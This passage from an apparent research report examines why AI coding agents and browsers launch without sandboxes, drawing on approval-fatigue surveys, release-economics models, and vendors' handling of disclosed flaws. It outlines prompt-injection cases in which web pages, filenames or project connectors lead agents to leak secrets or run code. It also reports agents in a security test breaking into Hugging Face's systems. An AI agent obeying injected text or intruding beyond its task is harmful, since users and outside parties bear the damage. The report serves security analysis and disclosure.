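The sample was small and unusually technical. Prasakis recruited through a professional network, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online forums, and a third of the agent users worked in security. Prasakis treats the results as anecdotal and expects the real share of sandbox users to be well below 38.2%.

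The survey may undercount sandbox use. Seven of the 35 people who answered "never" said their coding agent's built-in sandbox was enough, and some of them may have had one running, as Codex users do by default. But 59 of the 68 respondents used Claude Code, where the built-in sandbox is off by default, so others among the seven may have been relying on protection they didn't have.

### The cost of permission prompts

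Permission prompts are tiring. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that prompts defeat the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions in the survey that followed, fewer than half said they read requests carefully, about a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

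This gradual loss of attention is called approval fatigue. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found it even among careful ones. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

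Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

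Developers were most careful about requests to read secrets and other sensitive files, which 21% often approved without close review. They were least careful about requests to access the internet and outside services, which 36% often approved without close review. Default sandboxes tend to block this access, and people on Cursor's forum have complained about the restriction.

These are developers' accounts of their own habits, and neither survey used a representative sample. Approving a request without studying it is often reasonable, such as when the same harmless test command has already come up many times.

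The same caution applies to Anthropic's best-known figure, that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate could mean that users had stopped reading the prompts or that nearly all the requests were fine, and Anthropic thinks most probably were fine.

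Anthropic therefore paid for a study that could tell the two apart. In it, 1,053 professional testers used Claude Code in a specially built environment, and partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People might be more careful with their own files than with a test environment, so the refusal rate in real use could be higher. Still, a decline that steep is hard to explain except by fatigue.

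Many users respond to the fatigue by turning off the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Users do turn off protections that annoy them, but the protection in this case was the prompts, which Anthropic had chosen over a default sandbox.

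### What the vendors measured

A sandbox can spare users most of these interruptions, because an agent doesn't need to ask about a command that can do little harm. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026). If these figures are roughly right, isolation is in some ways less of a burden on users than permission prompts.

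Both companies measured their own products, though, and counted only interruptions. Anthropic's 84% figure comes from use inside the company, where engineers are probably better than most at configuring Claude Code and can ask the people who built it for help. The figure does not show how many commands failed in the sandbox, how long the setup took, or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

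Cursor's 40% figure counts only how often agents stop, so an agent that cannot reach a database and carries on without testing its work would count as an improvement. The sandboxed group may also have contained mainly projects that suit a sandbox, if users whose projects broke in it had already turned it off. Neither company has published a fair test, which would assign the setting at random and count finished tasks as well as interruptions.

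Anthropic's choice of default suggests that the unmeasured drawbacks of isolation are substantial. On August 14, 2026, it began to replace Claude Code's prompts with auto mode for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, but the mode does not close the network. In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did.

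By then Anthropic had offered a working sandbox for almost ten months and knew how many prompts it prevented. It still made the classifier the default and kept the sandbox optional. The maintenance burden that Anthropic describes explains that decision much better than a launch deadline does.

### When isolation and convenience conflict

Isolation is convenient when a task stays inside the sandbox. An agent that edits files, compiles code and runs tests with packages already in the project folder rarely needs anything else, so the sandbox spares the user a long series of permission requests, and the user seldom notices its limits. Developers seem to like this arrangement. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy,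 more than half of the responses were requests for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible.

A sandbox spares users from permission prompts only if the vendor removes the prompts. In *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, a user who was already working in a sandboxed environment complained that the agent still asked for permission every few seconds, so they had the inconvenience of both the sandbox and the prompts.

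Isolation becomes a problem when most of the work is outside the sandbox. In June 2026, a Cursor user argued in *Deep dive on sandbox* that agents need a terminal mainly to operate cloud services and test connections between systems, and that the sandbox was "just a useless obstacle" to both. Cursor's staff answered that agents also use the terminal for ordinary file work, and that without the sandbox, a mistake there could damage anything on the machine. Both had a point. Nearly every command this user found useful needed access outside the sandbox, while someone building a small program with no outside connections might never have noticed the restrictions.

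Vendors can make isolation less disruptive while keeping it on by default, as Zed did with requests for extra access and Cursor did with a built-in list of permitted addresses. Each exception brings back either a prompt to read or a route by which data can leave, so vendors have to decide which of these their users will tolerate.

No vendor has published the share of users who turn off a sandbox that was on by default, which would best test the friction explanation. Even if that share were large, those users would at least have made a choice. People who have never considered a sandbox get whatever the default is, which is a sandbox in Codex and none in Claude Code. They made up nearly a third of all agent users in Prasakis's survey, which included many security professionals, and they are probably a larger share of ordinary users.

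## Is release pressure the cause?

Friction can explain why a vendor leaves a finished sandbox switched off, while release pressure would explain why the sandbox wasn't finished at launch. Under release pressure, the vendor wants the sandbox, but every week of waiting means lost sales or lets a rival get ahead. Economists have modelled this choice for ordinary software, and their models help to show when releasing an incomplete product early is profitable.

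### Selling first and fixing later

In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) model a company that can release a buggy product early and pay to repair it afterwards. Patching software costs about the same for a thousand users as for ten million, because copying it costs almost nothing, whereas a carmaker with a faulty brake has to repair every car. A larger market therefore lowers the software company's cost per repaired copy and makes it more profitable to release early and patch later. A company that has invested in patching can also enter the market sooner.

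When Arora and colleagues add a competitor to the model, the company with the more valuable product always releases it earlier than a monopolist would, and with more bugs. Its customers can still be better off, because they get the product sooner and receive better support afterwards.

A software monopolist releases its product later than would be best for society, and with fewer bugs. This is probably because customers benefit from getting the product sooner, but the monopolist can't capture all of that benefit in the price, so it gives too little weight to speed. This result still appears in the 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later*. Releasing a product with gaps can therefore be the right decision if patches work and the people who bear the risk are the ones who benefit from the product.

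August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, add another reason to release early, which is that users find bugs for the company. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day by 2010. In their model, the number of bugs that come to light in a given period after release is

undiscovered bugs × users × share of users who send reports × detection rate per reporting user.

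A popular product can therefore get much more testing after release than the company could do alone. But the company also loses goodwill in proportion to the number of users and the number of remaining bugs, so a bug does the least damage if it appears while few people have the product. This is a decent argument for small previews. Perplexity first sold Comet only to people paying $200 a month, and Anthropic first offered Cowork on its most expensive plans.

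The argument is weaker for missing isolation. A program that crashes can send a report, but an agent that can read its user's cloud keys runs without any error, so someone has to look for the problem to find it.

Vendors may not be more careful when defects cost them more. *Patching the Cloud* (Choudhary and Zhang, 2015) compares vendors that run their software on their own computers, for customers to use over the internet, with vendors whose customers run the software themselves. The vendors that host their software bear more of the cost of defects, but they do best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller share of them. They also earn more overall. Hosted software isn't necessarily too buggy, though, since it may still have fewer defects after patching than would be best for society.

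### A worked example

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, much simpler than any of these models. A vendor has an agent ready to sell and could spend another eight weeks building a sandbox for it. It ships early when

r × D > R + p × s × L

Here r is weekly sales revenue and D is the delay in weeks. R is the extra cost of adding the sandbox after launch, p is the chance of a serious incident before the vendor adds it, L is the total loss from such an incident, and s is the share of L that the vendor bears.

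Suppose an agent would earn $2 million a week, so delaying release eight weeks to finish the sandbox costs $16 million. Adding the sandbox after release costs an extra $3 million and leaves a 10% chance of an incident that causes $200 million in losses, for an expected loss of $20 million. If the vendor bears 10% of that loss, early release costs it $3 million plus $2 million, or $5 million, so it ships early. It waits if it bears 75%, because early release then costs $18 million. The two options cost the same when the vendor bears 65%.

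At a 10% share, other people bear $18 million of the expected loss, and the vendor has no financial reason to count it. (They would also lose eight weeks' use of the agent, which the formula leaves out.)

The length of the delay matters just as much. At the same 10% share, the vendor would delay release to add a sandbox if the work took less than two and a half weeks. Companies that can assemble a sandbox from existing parts should therefore include one even when they are in a hurry.

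The result for hosted software shows where the formula is too simple. Customers may pay more for a product if the vendor bears more of the risk, so r can rise with s. If revenue rose to $2.5 million a week, waiting would cost $20 million, and the vendor would ship early even if it bore 75% of the losses.

### Why a late sandbox is not an ordinary patch

An ordinary patch makes a program do what its users thought it already did. A sandbox added after release breaks scripts and connectors that people already rely on, so the disruption grows with the number of users. Adding one is therefore more like a carmaker's recall than like the patches in the economic models.

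In the summer of 2026, agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then halted research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each type of work individually before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that meeting the new isolation and security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI made these changes on its own computers for its own staff, but a vendor that adds isolation to a product has to change its customers' computers, and those customers can complain or leave.

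Patching late also does nothing about data that has already leaked. Users can change a stolen password, but a private email stays exposed once a stranger has read it.

The difficulty of retrofitting a sandbox should make a sensible vendor more willing to delay release, because it makes R large. Shipping without a sandbox is most attractive to a vendor that underestimates this difficulty or never expects to turn the sandbox on for everyone. In the latter case, R is close to zero because there will be no retrofit.

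### Launches that companies postponed

Vendors do sometimes delay a release. OpenAI was among the first companies to work on agents, but it released Operator after Anthropic had released its first agent that could control a computer. The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly planning AI agent "Operator" for January launch* (2024) relays a report by The Information that worries about prompt injection had delayed the launch. Bloomberg reported a January date in November 2024, and OpenAI kept to it, so most of the delay probably came before that report, though its length isn't public.

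Some OpenAI staff criticized Anthropic for releasing an agent first. According to Landymore, in *There’s a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered “Agents”*, they were surprised by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude, since it acknowledged the danger of prompt injection and advised developers to take their own steps to isolate Claude from sensitive data. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said that OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for a similar release.

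This is criticism of a competitor, partly from anonymous employees, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in making its lateness look responsible. Zaremba's remark is still informative, because if OpenAI expected more public anger than Anthropic would face for the same failure, it expected to bear a larger share of the loss. In that case, the worked example favours waiting.

When Operator launched, its browser ran on OpenAI's own computers, and Futurism notes that it needed the user's approval before any significant action. The delay did not solve prompt injection. Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found injections that worked against Operator. Hosting the browser limited what such attacks could reach, but nothing public shows whether OpenAI decided to do this during the delay or had already planned it.

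Microsoft's Recall is a clearer case of isolation improving because a company waited, although it is a search feature, not an agent. It regularly takes screenshots so that users can find things again later. Microsoft announced it on May 20, 2024, and planned to release a preview on June 18 with a new line of PCs. Critics objected to a searchable record of everything on the screen, which Microsoft had planned to turn on by default.

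On June 7, Microsoft made Recall opt-in and promised to decrypt the pictures only after users had proved their identity. Six days later, it withdrew Recall from the launch (*Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, Microsoft, 2024). It then missed an October release date. According to Voss, testers received the new version in November 2024 and the general public in April 2025, ten months after the original date.

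The new version was much better isolated. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes how Recall processes the pictures in an enclave, an area of memory that the hypervisor isolates from the rest of Windows, including its kernel and administrators. Microsoft's security team tested the design for months, and the company hired an outside firm to do the same.

Microsoft could clearly build a more secure design than the one it had planned to release in June. But it hasn't said that it left out the enclave to meet the date, and it may have considered the first design good enough, as some observers did. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delays Recall Again* argues that Recall was never a security concern, because the new PCs were so well protected, and that negative feedback caused the delay. SC Magazine links the June changes to criticism of Recall's security risks. If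 Microsoft's engineers shared Thurrott's confidence, a mistaken threat model explains the original design better than haste does, and the criticism then led Microsoft to delay the release. Microsoft could also launch the PCs without Recall, an option that a company whose only product is an agent doesn't have.

The third delay concerned Astra, a model OpenAI was developing. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities in Astra. OpenAI's rules define these as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a pause in all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model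 citing cyber capabilities* quotes Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back its largest training run until August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release. OpenAI announced Astra in early September, when its president, Greg Brockman, discussed it in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, so the public delay probably lasted only weeks.

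OpenAI accepted that delay because of Astra's abilities, not because customers' computers lacked a sandbox, and the new isolation protected OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI had also committed in advance, in rules it first published in 2023, to act when a model became this capable. The threshold depends on what a model can do, so a company could release an agent built on a weaker model with no sandbox and never cross it.

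Anthropic had moved the other way in February 2026, when it weakened a commitment to pause training if a model outgrew its controls. It argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the result could be "a world that is less safe". This is an unusually open statement that rivals' behaviour affects a company's willingness to wait, but it too concerns training models rather than sandboxing in products.

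### What the other explanations predict

The explanations make different predictions, though few products fit only one of them.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A case that fits | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release pressure | Known gaps at launch that close when engineers have time | Antigravity's missing sandbox | Claude Code's sandbox, finished but off by default a year later |
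| User friction | Finished sandboxes that stay off or have many exceptions | Claude Code | Zed, which turned its sandbox on for everyone |
| Immature technology | Similar gaps in all products on the same system | Codex on Windows | Claude Code on macOS, where Codex had a sandbox |
| Mistaken threat model | Gaps that bring the vendor no benefit and that it fixes once it learns of them | Trust checks that ran too late | Cowork's January leak, which Anthropic knew about |
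| Belief that users carry the risk | Warnings and advice instead of limits | OpenClaw | Cowork's virtual machine |

Most of these explanations still depend on release pressure. In the worked example, immature technology makes the delay longer. A mistaken threat model makes the vendor underestimate the chance or size of a loss, and a belief that users carry the risk makes the vendor's own share look small. Each of them makes early release more attractive, but the vendor still needs something to gain from shipping sooner, even if it only saves some engineers' time.

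User friction is a different cause from release pressure. Even if a sandbox is finished and would not delay the release, the fear of annoying users gives the vendor a reason to leave it off. A useful way to test for release pressure is therefore to ask whether the vendor would have included the protection if delaying the release had no downside.

Immature technology is also only a partial explanation. Nobody knows how to make a model immune to prompt injection, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI calls firm guarantees against it "challenging". This explains why agents follow malicious instructions, but not why an agent that follows one can reach the user's whole disk. Virtual machines, separate browser profiles and Apple's Seatbelt could have limited that access and all existed before these products did, though Windows is the main exception.

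### Different products from the same company

Codex gives the cleanest comparison because the company and the product are the same and only the operating system differs. The difficulty of building a Windows sandbox must account for most of the gap between Windows and the other systems. But OpenAI could have kept Codex off Windows for as long as the sandbox took to build, and it chose not to, presumably because of some mixture of commercial interest and demand from Windows users.

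Anthropic's products are harder to explain by haste. Claude Code launched with permission prompts, while Cowork, whose final assembly took about a week and a half, launched in a virtual machine. If time were the main constraint, Cowork should have had the weaker protection. Anthropic said it chose the virtual machine because office workers, unlike developers, couldn't judge a command. By January 2026 it also knew about approval fatigue and had more parts to build with. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out release pressure on the original Claude Code, but it does show that a tight schedule doesn't have to mean weak isolation. The worked example also suggests this when the parts are already available.

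Cowork's January leak is harder to explain, because Anthropic knew about the flaw before launch and began a repair within two days of PromptArmor's disclosure. If the repair was that easy, waiting for it would have delayed the launch very little, so release pressure can explain the decision to launch without it only if Anthropic thought the leak hardly mattered. Anthropic's advice to keep sensitive files away from Cowork suggests that it was leaving part of the risk to users.

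OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, like Operator, had its own virtual computer, as Isa Fulford, who worked on it, explains in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. Three months later, in Atlas, OpenAI let an agent use the accounts its user was already logged in to. Prompt injection was still unsolved, so better technology can't account for the change. In the meantime, Perplexity had made Comet free for everyone and Google had previewed an agent for Chrome, so competition is a plausible cause. But people also want an agent that can use their accounts without making them log in again, so OpenAI might have built logged-in mode even if it had been in no hurry.

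Google provides the strongest evidence that release pressure is a cause. When it launched Antigravity in November 2025, it already offered several kinds of sandbox in Gemini CLI, and the weaknesses Antigravity inherited from Windsurf had been public for three months. Antigravity had a strict mode by January, so Google evidently knew how to build the missing protection and could add it quickly. However, a large company doesn't always rush. Google's Chrome team published its agent's security design almost two months before releasing the agent. Chrome already had a very large user base to lose, while Antigravity was trying to attract its first users.

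Even for Antigravity, release pressure is only a partial explanation. Google added the terminal sandbox after launch and had it off by default, a choice that a shortage of time before launch can't explain.

### Different products in the same market

Competition can't have forced vendors to launch without a sandbox, at least on macOS and Linux. Latecomers should have been under the most pressure to leave one out, but Codex CLI launched two months after Claude Code and seems to have had a sandbox from its first months. OpenAI was at least as exposed to competition as Anthropic. Making Seatbelt work with developers' tools would have taken Anthropic time, but OpenAI had to do that work too.

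Brave's separate browser profile is weaker evidence of the same kind. Brave released its agent as an opt-in experiment, so it had little to lose from a slow start or from users finding the agent inconvenient.

OpenClaw is evidence against release pressure as the cause. It is a free, open-source project, so its maintainers had no subscription revenue to lose by waiting. They may have cared about attention and about keeping up with other projects, but they had the sandbox ready by February 2026 and still had it turned off in September. They also openly defended that choice as right for a personal assistant that one person trusts. The friction a sandbox adds and a belief that users should manage their own risk explain OpenClaw much better than a deadline does.

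Cursor and Zed both launched without a sandbox and later turned one on by default. A shortage of time before launch could explain this, but the companies may instead have trusted permission prompts at first and later found them inadequate. Cursor's account of allowlists that proved too broad supports the second explanation. Both sandboxes also arrived long after launch, which suggests that delaying release by a few weeks would not have been enough to include them.

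These cases suggest that release pressure decided some launches, most plausibly those of Antigravity and Codex on Windows. It does not explain well why vendors finished some protections but left them turned off. Vendors that did ship early usually also had reason to think that users would bear most of any loss or that permission prompts would prevent it.

### What insiders have said

As of early December 2026, there is no public statement from an employee or executive that a company dropped a particular isolation protection from an agent to meet a launch date. Such a statement would be the most direct evidence that release pressure is the cause.

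Several people have made the more general complaint. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports his accusation. That summer, an anonymous OpenAI employee told The Washington Post that the company had planned a launch party before it knew whether the product was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," the employee said, according to TechYes. This comes closest to the missing statement because it links a launch date to a particular safety step, though that step was testing rather than sandboxing.

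In 2026, Mrinank Sharma resigned as head of safeguards research at Anthropic. ABC15 reports that Sharma found it hard to ensure that the organization's principles really guided its actions. Sharma did not name a product.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's releases, left the company in October 2026 after three and a half years. In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson argued that rushing from launch to launch leaves OpenAI too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Simon (2026) interviewed Robinson about the same criticism in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

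OpenAI's method, as Robinson describes it, is very close to selling first and fixing later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay calling it "trial and error" that "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. If Robinson is right about the growing failures, each early release puts more at risk than the last, and an approach that made sense for a chatbot may not make sense for an agent with access to a company's files. But Robinson's description of the culture doesn't establish why a particular sandbox was missing.

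When vendors explain a particular gap, they give reasons other than release pressure. Anthropic thought that developers could judge Claude Code's requests. Google's engineer Parker said the company first released a simpler version of Chrome's limits on websites because it needed to see how much they interfered with real tasks. Wiesen, writing about Codex on Windows, described the technical obstacles but did not say why OpenAI had offered the product there before solving them.

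These explanations deserve some suspicion, since no company would want to tell customers that it left them exposed to meet a launch date. Former employees' silence on the question is also weak evidence against release pressure. Most of those who have spoken worked on model safety, and the engineers who decide whether a coding tool gets a sandbox may never have been asked, or may not be free to answer.

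We can only infer the role of release pressure from dates, designs and vendors' own accounts. These are enough to establish that OpenAI and Anthropic released agents with gaps they knew about, and that a comparable product sometimes already had the missing protection, but not what anyone would have done with another two months.

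## What do vendors do when a missing protection is reported?

Vendors rarely explain why an agent launched without a protection, but they have to take a position when a researcher reports the gap. The public record suggests that they usually fix a protection that exists but fails. If the protection never existed, they are more likely to add a warning or reply that the product works as intended.

### How vendors handle reports

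In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a vulnerability to the vendor privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. This gives the vendor time to protect its users, but it has to hurry because the vulnerability will be made public. The practice is a custom, apart from some recent legal duties to report.

A confirmed vulnerability often gets a CVE identifier, which lets companies check whether they are running an affected version. Many large vendors assign these identifiers for their own products, so the vendor is often the first to decide whether a reported problem is a vulnerability. Vendors also run bug bounties, which pay for reports within a published scope.

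These arrangements suit defects, meaning unintended behaviors that a patch can correct. An agent without a sandbox is working as designed, so even if a researcher shows how much damage could follow, the vendor can answer that the documentation describes this behavior and that the user accepted the risk.

Several vendors may also share the same design. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, describes how four coding agents started a project's own connectors as soon as the user agreed to trust the folder. The security company had reported this to Anthropic before checking the other three agents. It then decided that reporting to each vendor no longer made sense, because "you can responsibly disclose a vulnerability to a vendor, but not a convention".

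GitHub's bounty rules for Copilot exclude reports that show only that a stranger's text can influence the agent. A report may qualify if it shows a concrete result, such as access to another customer's data or an action that skipped a required confirmation. If the user approved a change, GitHub considers that "the outcome follows from your decision". The exclusion spares GitHub from paying repeatedly for proof that prompt injection works, which is already well known in the field. But if an agent was designed never to ask for confirmation, a report can't show that it skipped a required one, so reports of missing protections are less likely to qualify than reports of broken ones.

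### Patches, changed defaults and warnings

Vendors usually issue a patch when data or commands cross a promised boundary. In August 2025, GitHub closed a route through which Copilot Chat could leak private data, SecurityWeek reported. Two months later, Claude Code received a CVE identifier because a project could run commands before the user had answered the trust prompt. The advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), describes this as a bug in the prompt.

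Vendors occasionally treat a default setting as a vulnerability. Claude Code had a built-in list of commands treated as safe to run without asking the user. The list was so broad that an agent could read a file and send it over the network without the user's approval. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025) records this as a high-severity vulnerability with its own CVE identifier.

A vendor can also respond by making a warning clearer. In July 2025, Check Point's researchers reported that a project's hooks ran without further approval once the user had accepted Claude Code's trust prompt. Anthropic responded with a clearer prompt (Donenfeld and Vanunu, *Caught in the Hook*, 2026). It accepted the old wording as a vulnerability, conceding in its advisory that the wording "may not have been clear to a user" (GitLab, *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6*, 2025). Wiz's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* lists the severity as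 8.7 out of 10.

Vendors can classify the same finding differently. One IDEsaster finding was that agents could change an editor's settings without approval, which could lead to code execution. The Hacker News lists CVE identifiers for this in GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code and Zed, while Anthropic addressed it in Claude Code with a security warning. Another finding was a leak through addresses that the editor contacted automatically. Cursor, Roo Code and Junie received identifiers for it, Copilot and Kiro did not, and Anthropic again relied on a warning. Unlike a patch, which can protect everyone who installs it, a warning helps only users who read it and know what to do.

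AI browser vendors' responses differed even more. In June 2026, the security company LayerX published its finding that six products did not reliably stop a web page from directing the agent to a GitHub repository and getting it to disclose passwords: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude's Chrome extension. LayerX had reported the problem in October 2025. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers*, only OpenAI fixed it. Anthropic's patch did not fully stop LayerX's demonstration, and Perplexity closed the report.

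### Refusals

Mindgard reported a flaw in Antigravity on November 19, 2025, the day after the editor launched. A setting meant to keep the agent from writing outside the project folder did not work. A malicious project could therefore leave behind a command that ran whenever Antigravity started, even after the user reinstalled the editor.

Google closed the report on November 21 as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", saying it already knew about the issue. Mindgard disagreed, and its *Forced Descent* (2025) explains why. Google's page of known issues covered data leaks and commands run through the terminal tool, but this flaw used neither route. On that page, Google also invited reports of code execution when automatic terminal commands were off, and Mindgard's demonstration worked with them off.

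Google reopened the report the same day. On November 25, Mindgard noticed that Google had broadened the wording of the known issues without telling Mindgard, and published its findings. Later that day, Google said it had filed a bug with the product team, which would decide whether a fix was needed. It initially judged the flaw not severe enough for a reward.

Another researcher said publicly the same week that Google had also called a different Antigravity leak intended behavior (Willison, 2025). Google may have misclassified the report during a busy launch week, though this second case makes a simple mistake less likely. Google also listed the problem among issues it said it was working to fix, which makes "intended" an odd label.

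Microsoft took much longer to refuse a report about Copilot Chat. Tenable, a security company, had found that a file's name could steer the agent into running a program from the project. Tenable spent four weeks in the summer of 2025 finding out where to send the report, because GitHub directed it to a portal it couldn't use. It submitted the report to Microsoft on August 6, but Microsoft's requests for a video then went unread until September. On October 3, Microsoft replied that the behavior matched the intended design of Workspace Trust, the feature that asks whether a user trusts a project. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* states that there will be no fix.

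On February 25, 2026, just after Copilot CLI's general release, PromptArmor reported that some commands could bypass the approval step that GitHub promised in its documentation. GitHub rejected the report within a day, confirming the findings but calling them a known issue that did not pose "a significant security risk", according to PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware*.

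That decision is hard to defend. Under GitHub's current bounty rules, an action without its required confirmation may qualify, although the rules may have been different in February. Anthropic had also accepted a very similar problem in Claude Code's list of safe commands as a vulnerability. GitHub accepts some such reports, since GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Github/Copilot package* lists two other Copilot CLI flaws from 2026 that allowed code execution.

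In October 2026, GitHub refused another report about Copilot CLI. Adversa AI had shown that the tool could send a developer's production secrets to an outside server after reading a web page. The agent was in autopilot mode, which carries out steps without asking, and nothing else blocked the outgoing data. According to *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026), GitHub's position was that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content.

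### Did the user accept the risk?

The vendors have a good point about hostile projects. A developer who runs a stranger's tests runs the stranger's code, with or without an agent, and no trust prompt can make that safe. If vendors treated every harmful result of misplaced trust as a vulnerability, they would have to remove features that developers use deliberately, such as shared project settings.

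Some reported attacks also depend on particular conditions. In the October Copilot test, the user had turned on autopilot. One model carried out the attack in half of its attempts, and two others refused. Tenable's demonstration did not work every time, and some of its steps needed the user's approval.

These conditions may not be rare, however. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, so many developers may well use Copilot's autopilot too. Heaton adds that when Copilot selects the model automatically, the user doesn't see which one is running. Almost any web page counts as untrusted content, so GitHub's answer implies that people shouldn't let autopilot read the web while it can reach their secrets. That is sound advice, but it severely restricts an agent sold to work unattended.

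The researchers' main reply is that vendors hold users responsible for a choice that the vendors themselves designed. In Antigravity, the agent never finished loading if the user declined to trust a project, so users had little choice but to accept the risk if they wanted to use the product at all. Mindgard contrasts this with VS Code, where most features still work in an untrusted project.

The wording of the prompt that asks whether to trust a folder also matters, and it varied among the four coding agents that Adversa AI tested. Gemini CLI warned about the project's connectors and listed them by name, Cursor's terminal agent warned about them without a list, and Claude Code and Copilot CLI didn't mention them. All four preselected the answer that trusted the folder.

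An earlier version of Claude Code's prompt warned that a project's connectors could execute code, and it let the user trust the folder with the connectors disabled. Version 2.1 replaced this with a shorter question, which says that Claude Code can "read, edit, and execute files here". Adversa AI objected that connectors run with the user's full permissions and can reach files far outside the folder.

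Anthropic declined the report. It considers the trust prompt the security boundary for everything in a project's configuration, so code that runs after the user accepts is intended behavior. That position is consistent with the CVE it accepted for code that ran before the prompt, but less consistent with the 2025 advisory about unclear wording. The current prompt mentions executing files, the subject of that advisory, but gives users less information about connectors than the prompt it replaced.

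Claude Code also treats two similar risks differently. If a project's settings try to turn off permission checks, the user sees a separate red warning with "no" preselected. A project that starts its own connectors triggers no such warning. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different surfaces and the red warning is an extra layer of defense on one of them.

Adversa AI sells security for AI agents and has an interest in making the gap sound alarming, but anyone can read the prompts. Its argument is strongest for automated systems that run Claude Code without a person present, because the prompt never appears and no user can accept it. The operator chose to run the agent, but may not have chosen to run connectors that a stranger added in a proposed code change.

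### How long fixes take

For six reports about coding agents and browsers, the dates of both the report and the fix are public.

| Product | Protection that was missing or failed | Reported | Fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Clear warning that a project's hooks would run | July 21, 2025 | August 26, 2025 | 36 |
| Claude Code | Delay of connectors until the user trusts the project | September 3, 2025 | September 22, 2025 | 19 |
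| Claude Code | Delay of network requests until the user trusts the project | October 28, 2025 | December 28, 2025 | 61 |
| Comet | Barrier between the agent and local files | October 22, 2025 | Confirmed February 13, 2026 | 114 |
| Junie | Approval before commands that a project's guidelines requested | November 13, 2025 | By December 11, 2025 | 28 at most |
| Antigravity | Strict-mode limits on the file-search tool | January 6 or 7, 2026 | February 28, 2026 | 52 or 53 |

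The median is about 44 days. Comet's earlier flaw, from July 2025, seemed to be fixed after 19 days but wasn't. Mindgard's *Google Antigravity* (2025) lists Mindgard's first Antigravity report as fixed on November 15, three days before the product launched. At least one of those dates must be wrong, so the report can't go in the table.

Six cases are too few to rank the vendors, and three of them come from the same researchers and concern the same product. The sample also leaves out every report that a vendor refused, because those have no fix date. The average time to fix therefore makes vendors look faster than they are.

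The dates suggest that getting a vendor to accept a report can matter more than how quickly its engineers work. Once a vendor accepted a report, the repair took weeks or a few months. But none of these repairs added a sandbox to a product that lacked one. Most made an existing check run earlier or cover more, which is much less work than adding a sandbox.

### Does publicity make vendors act faster?

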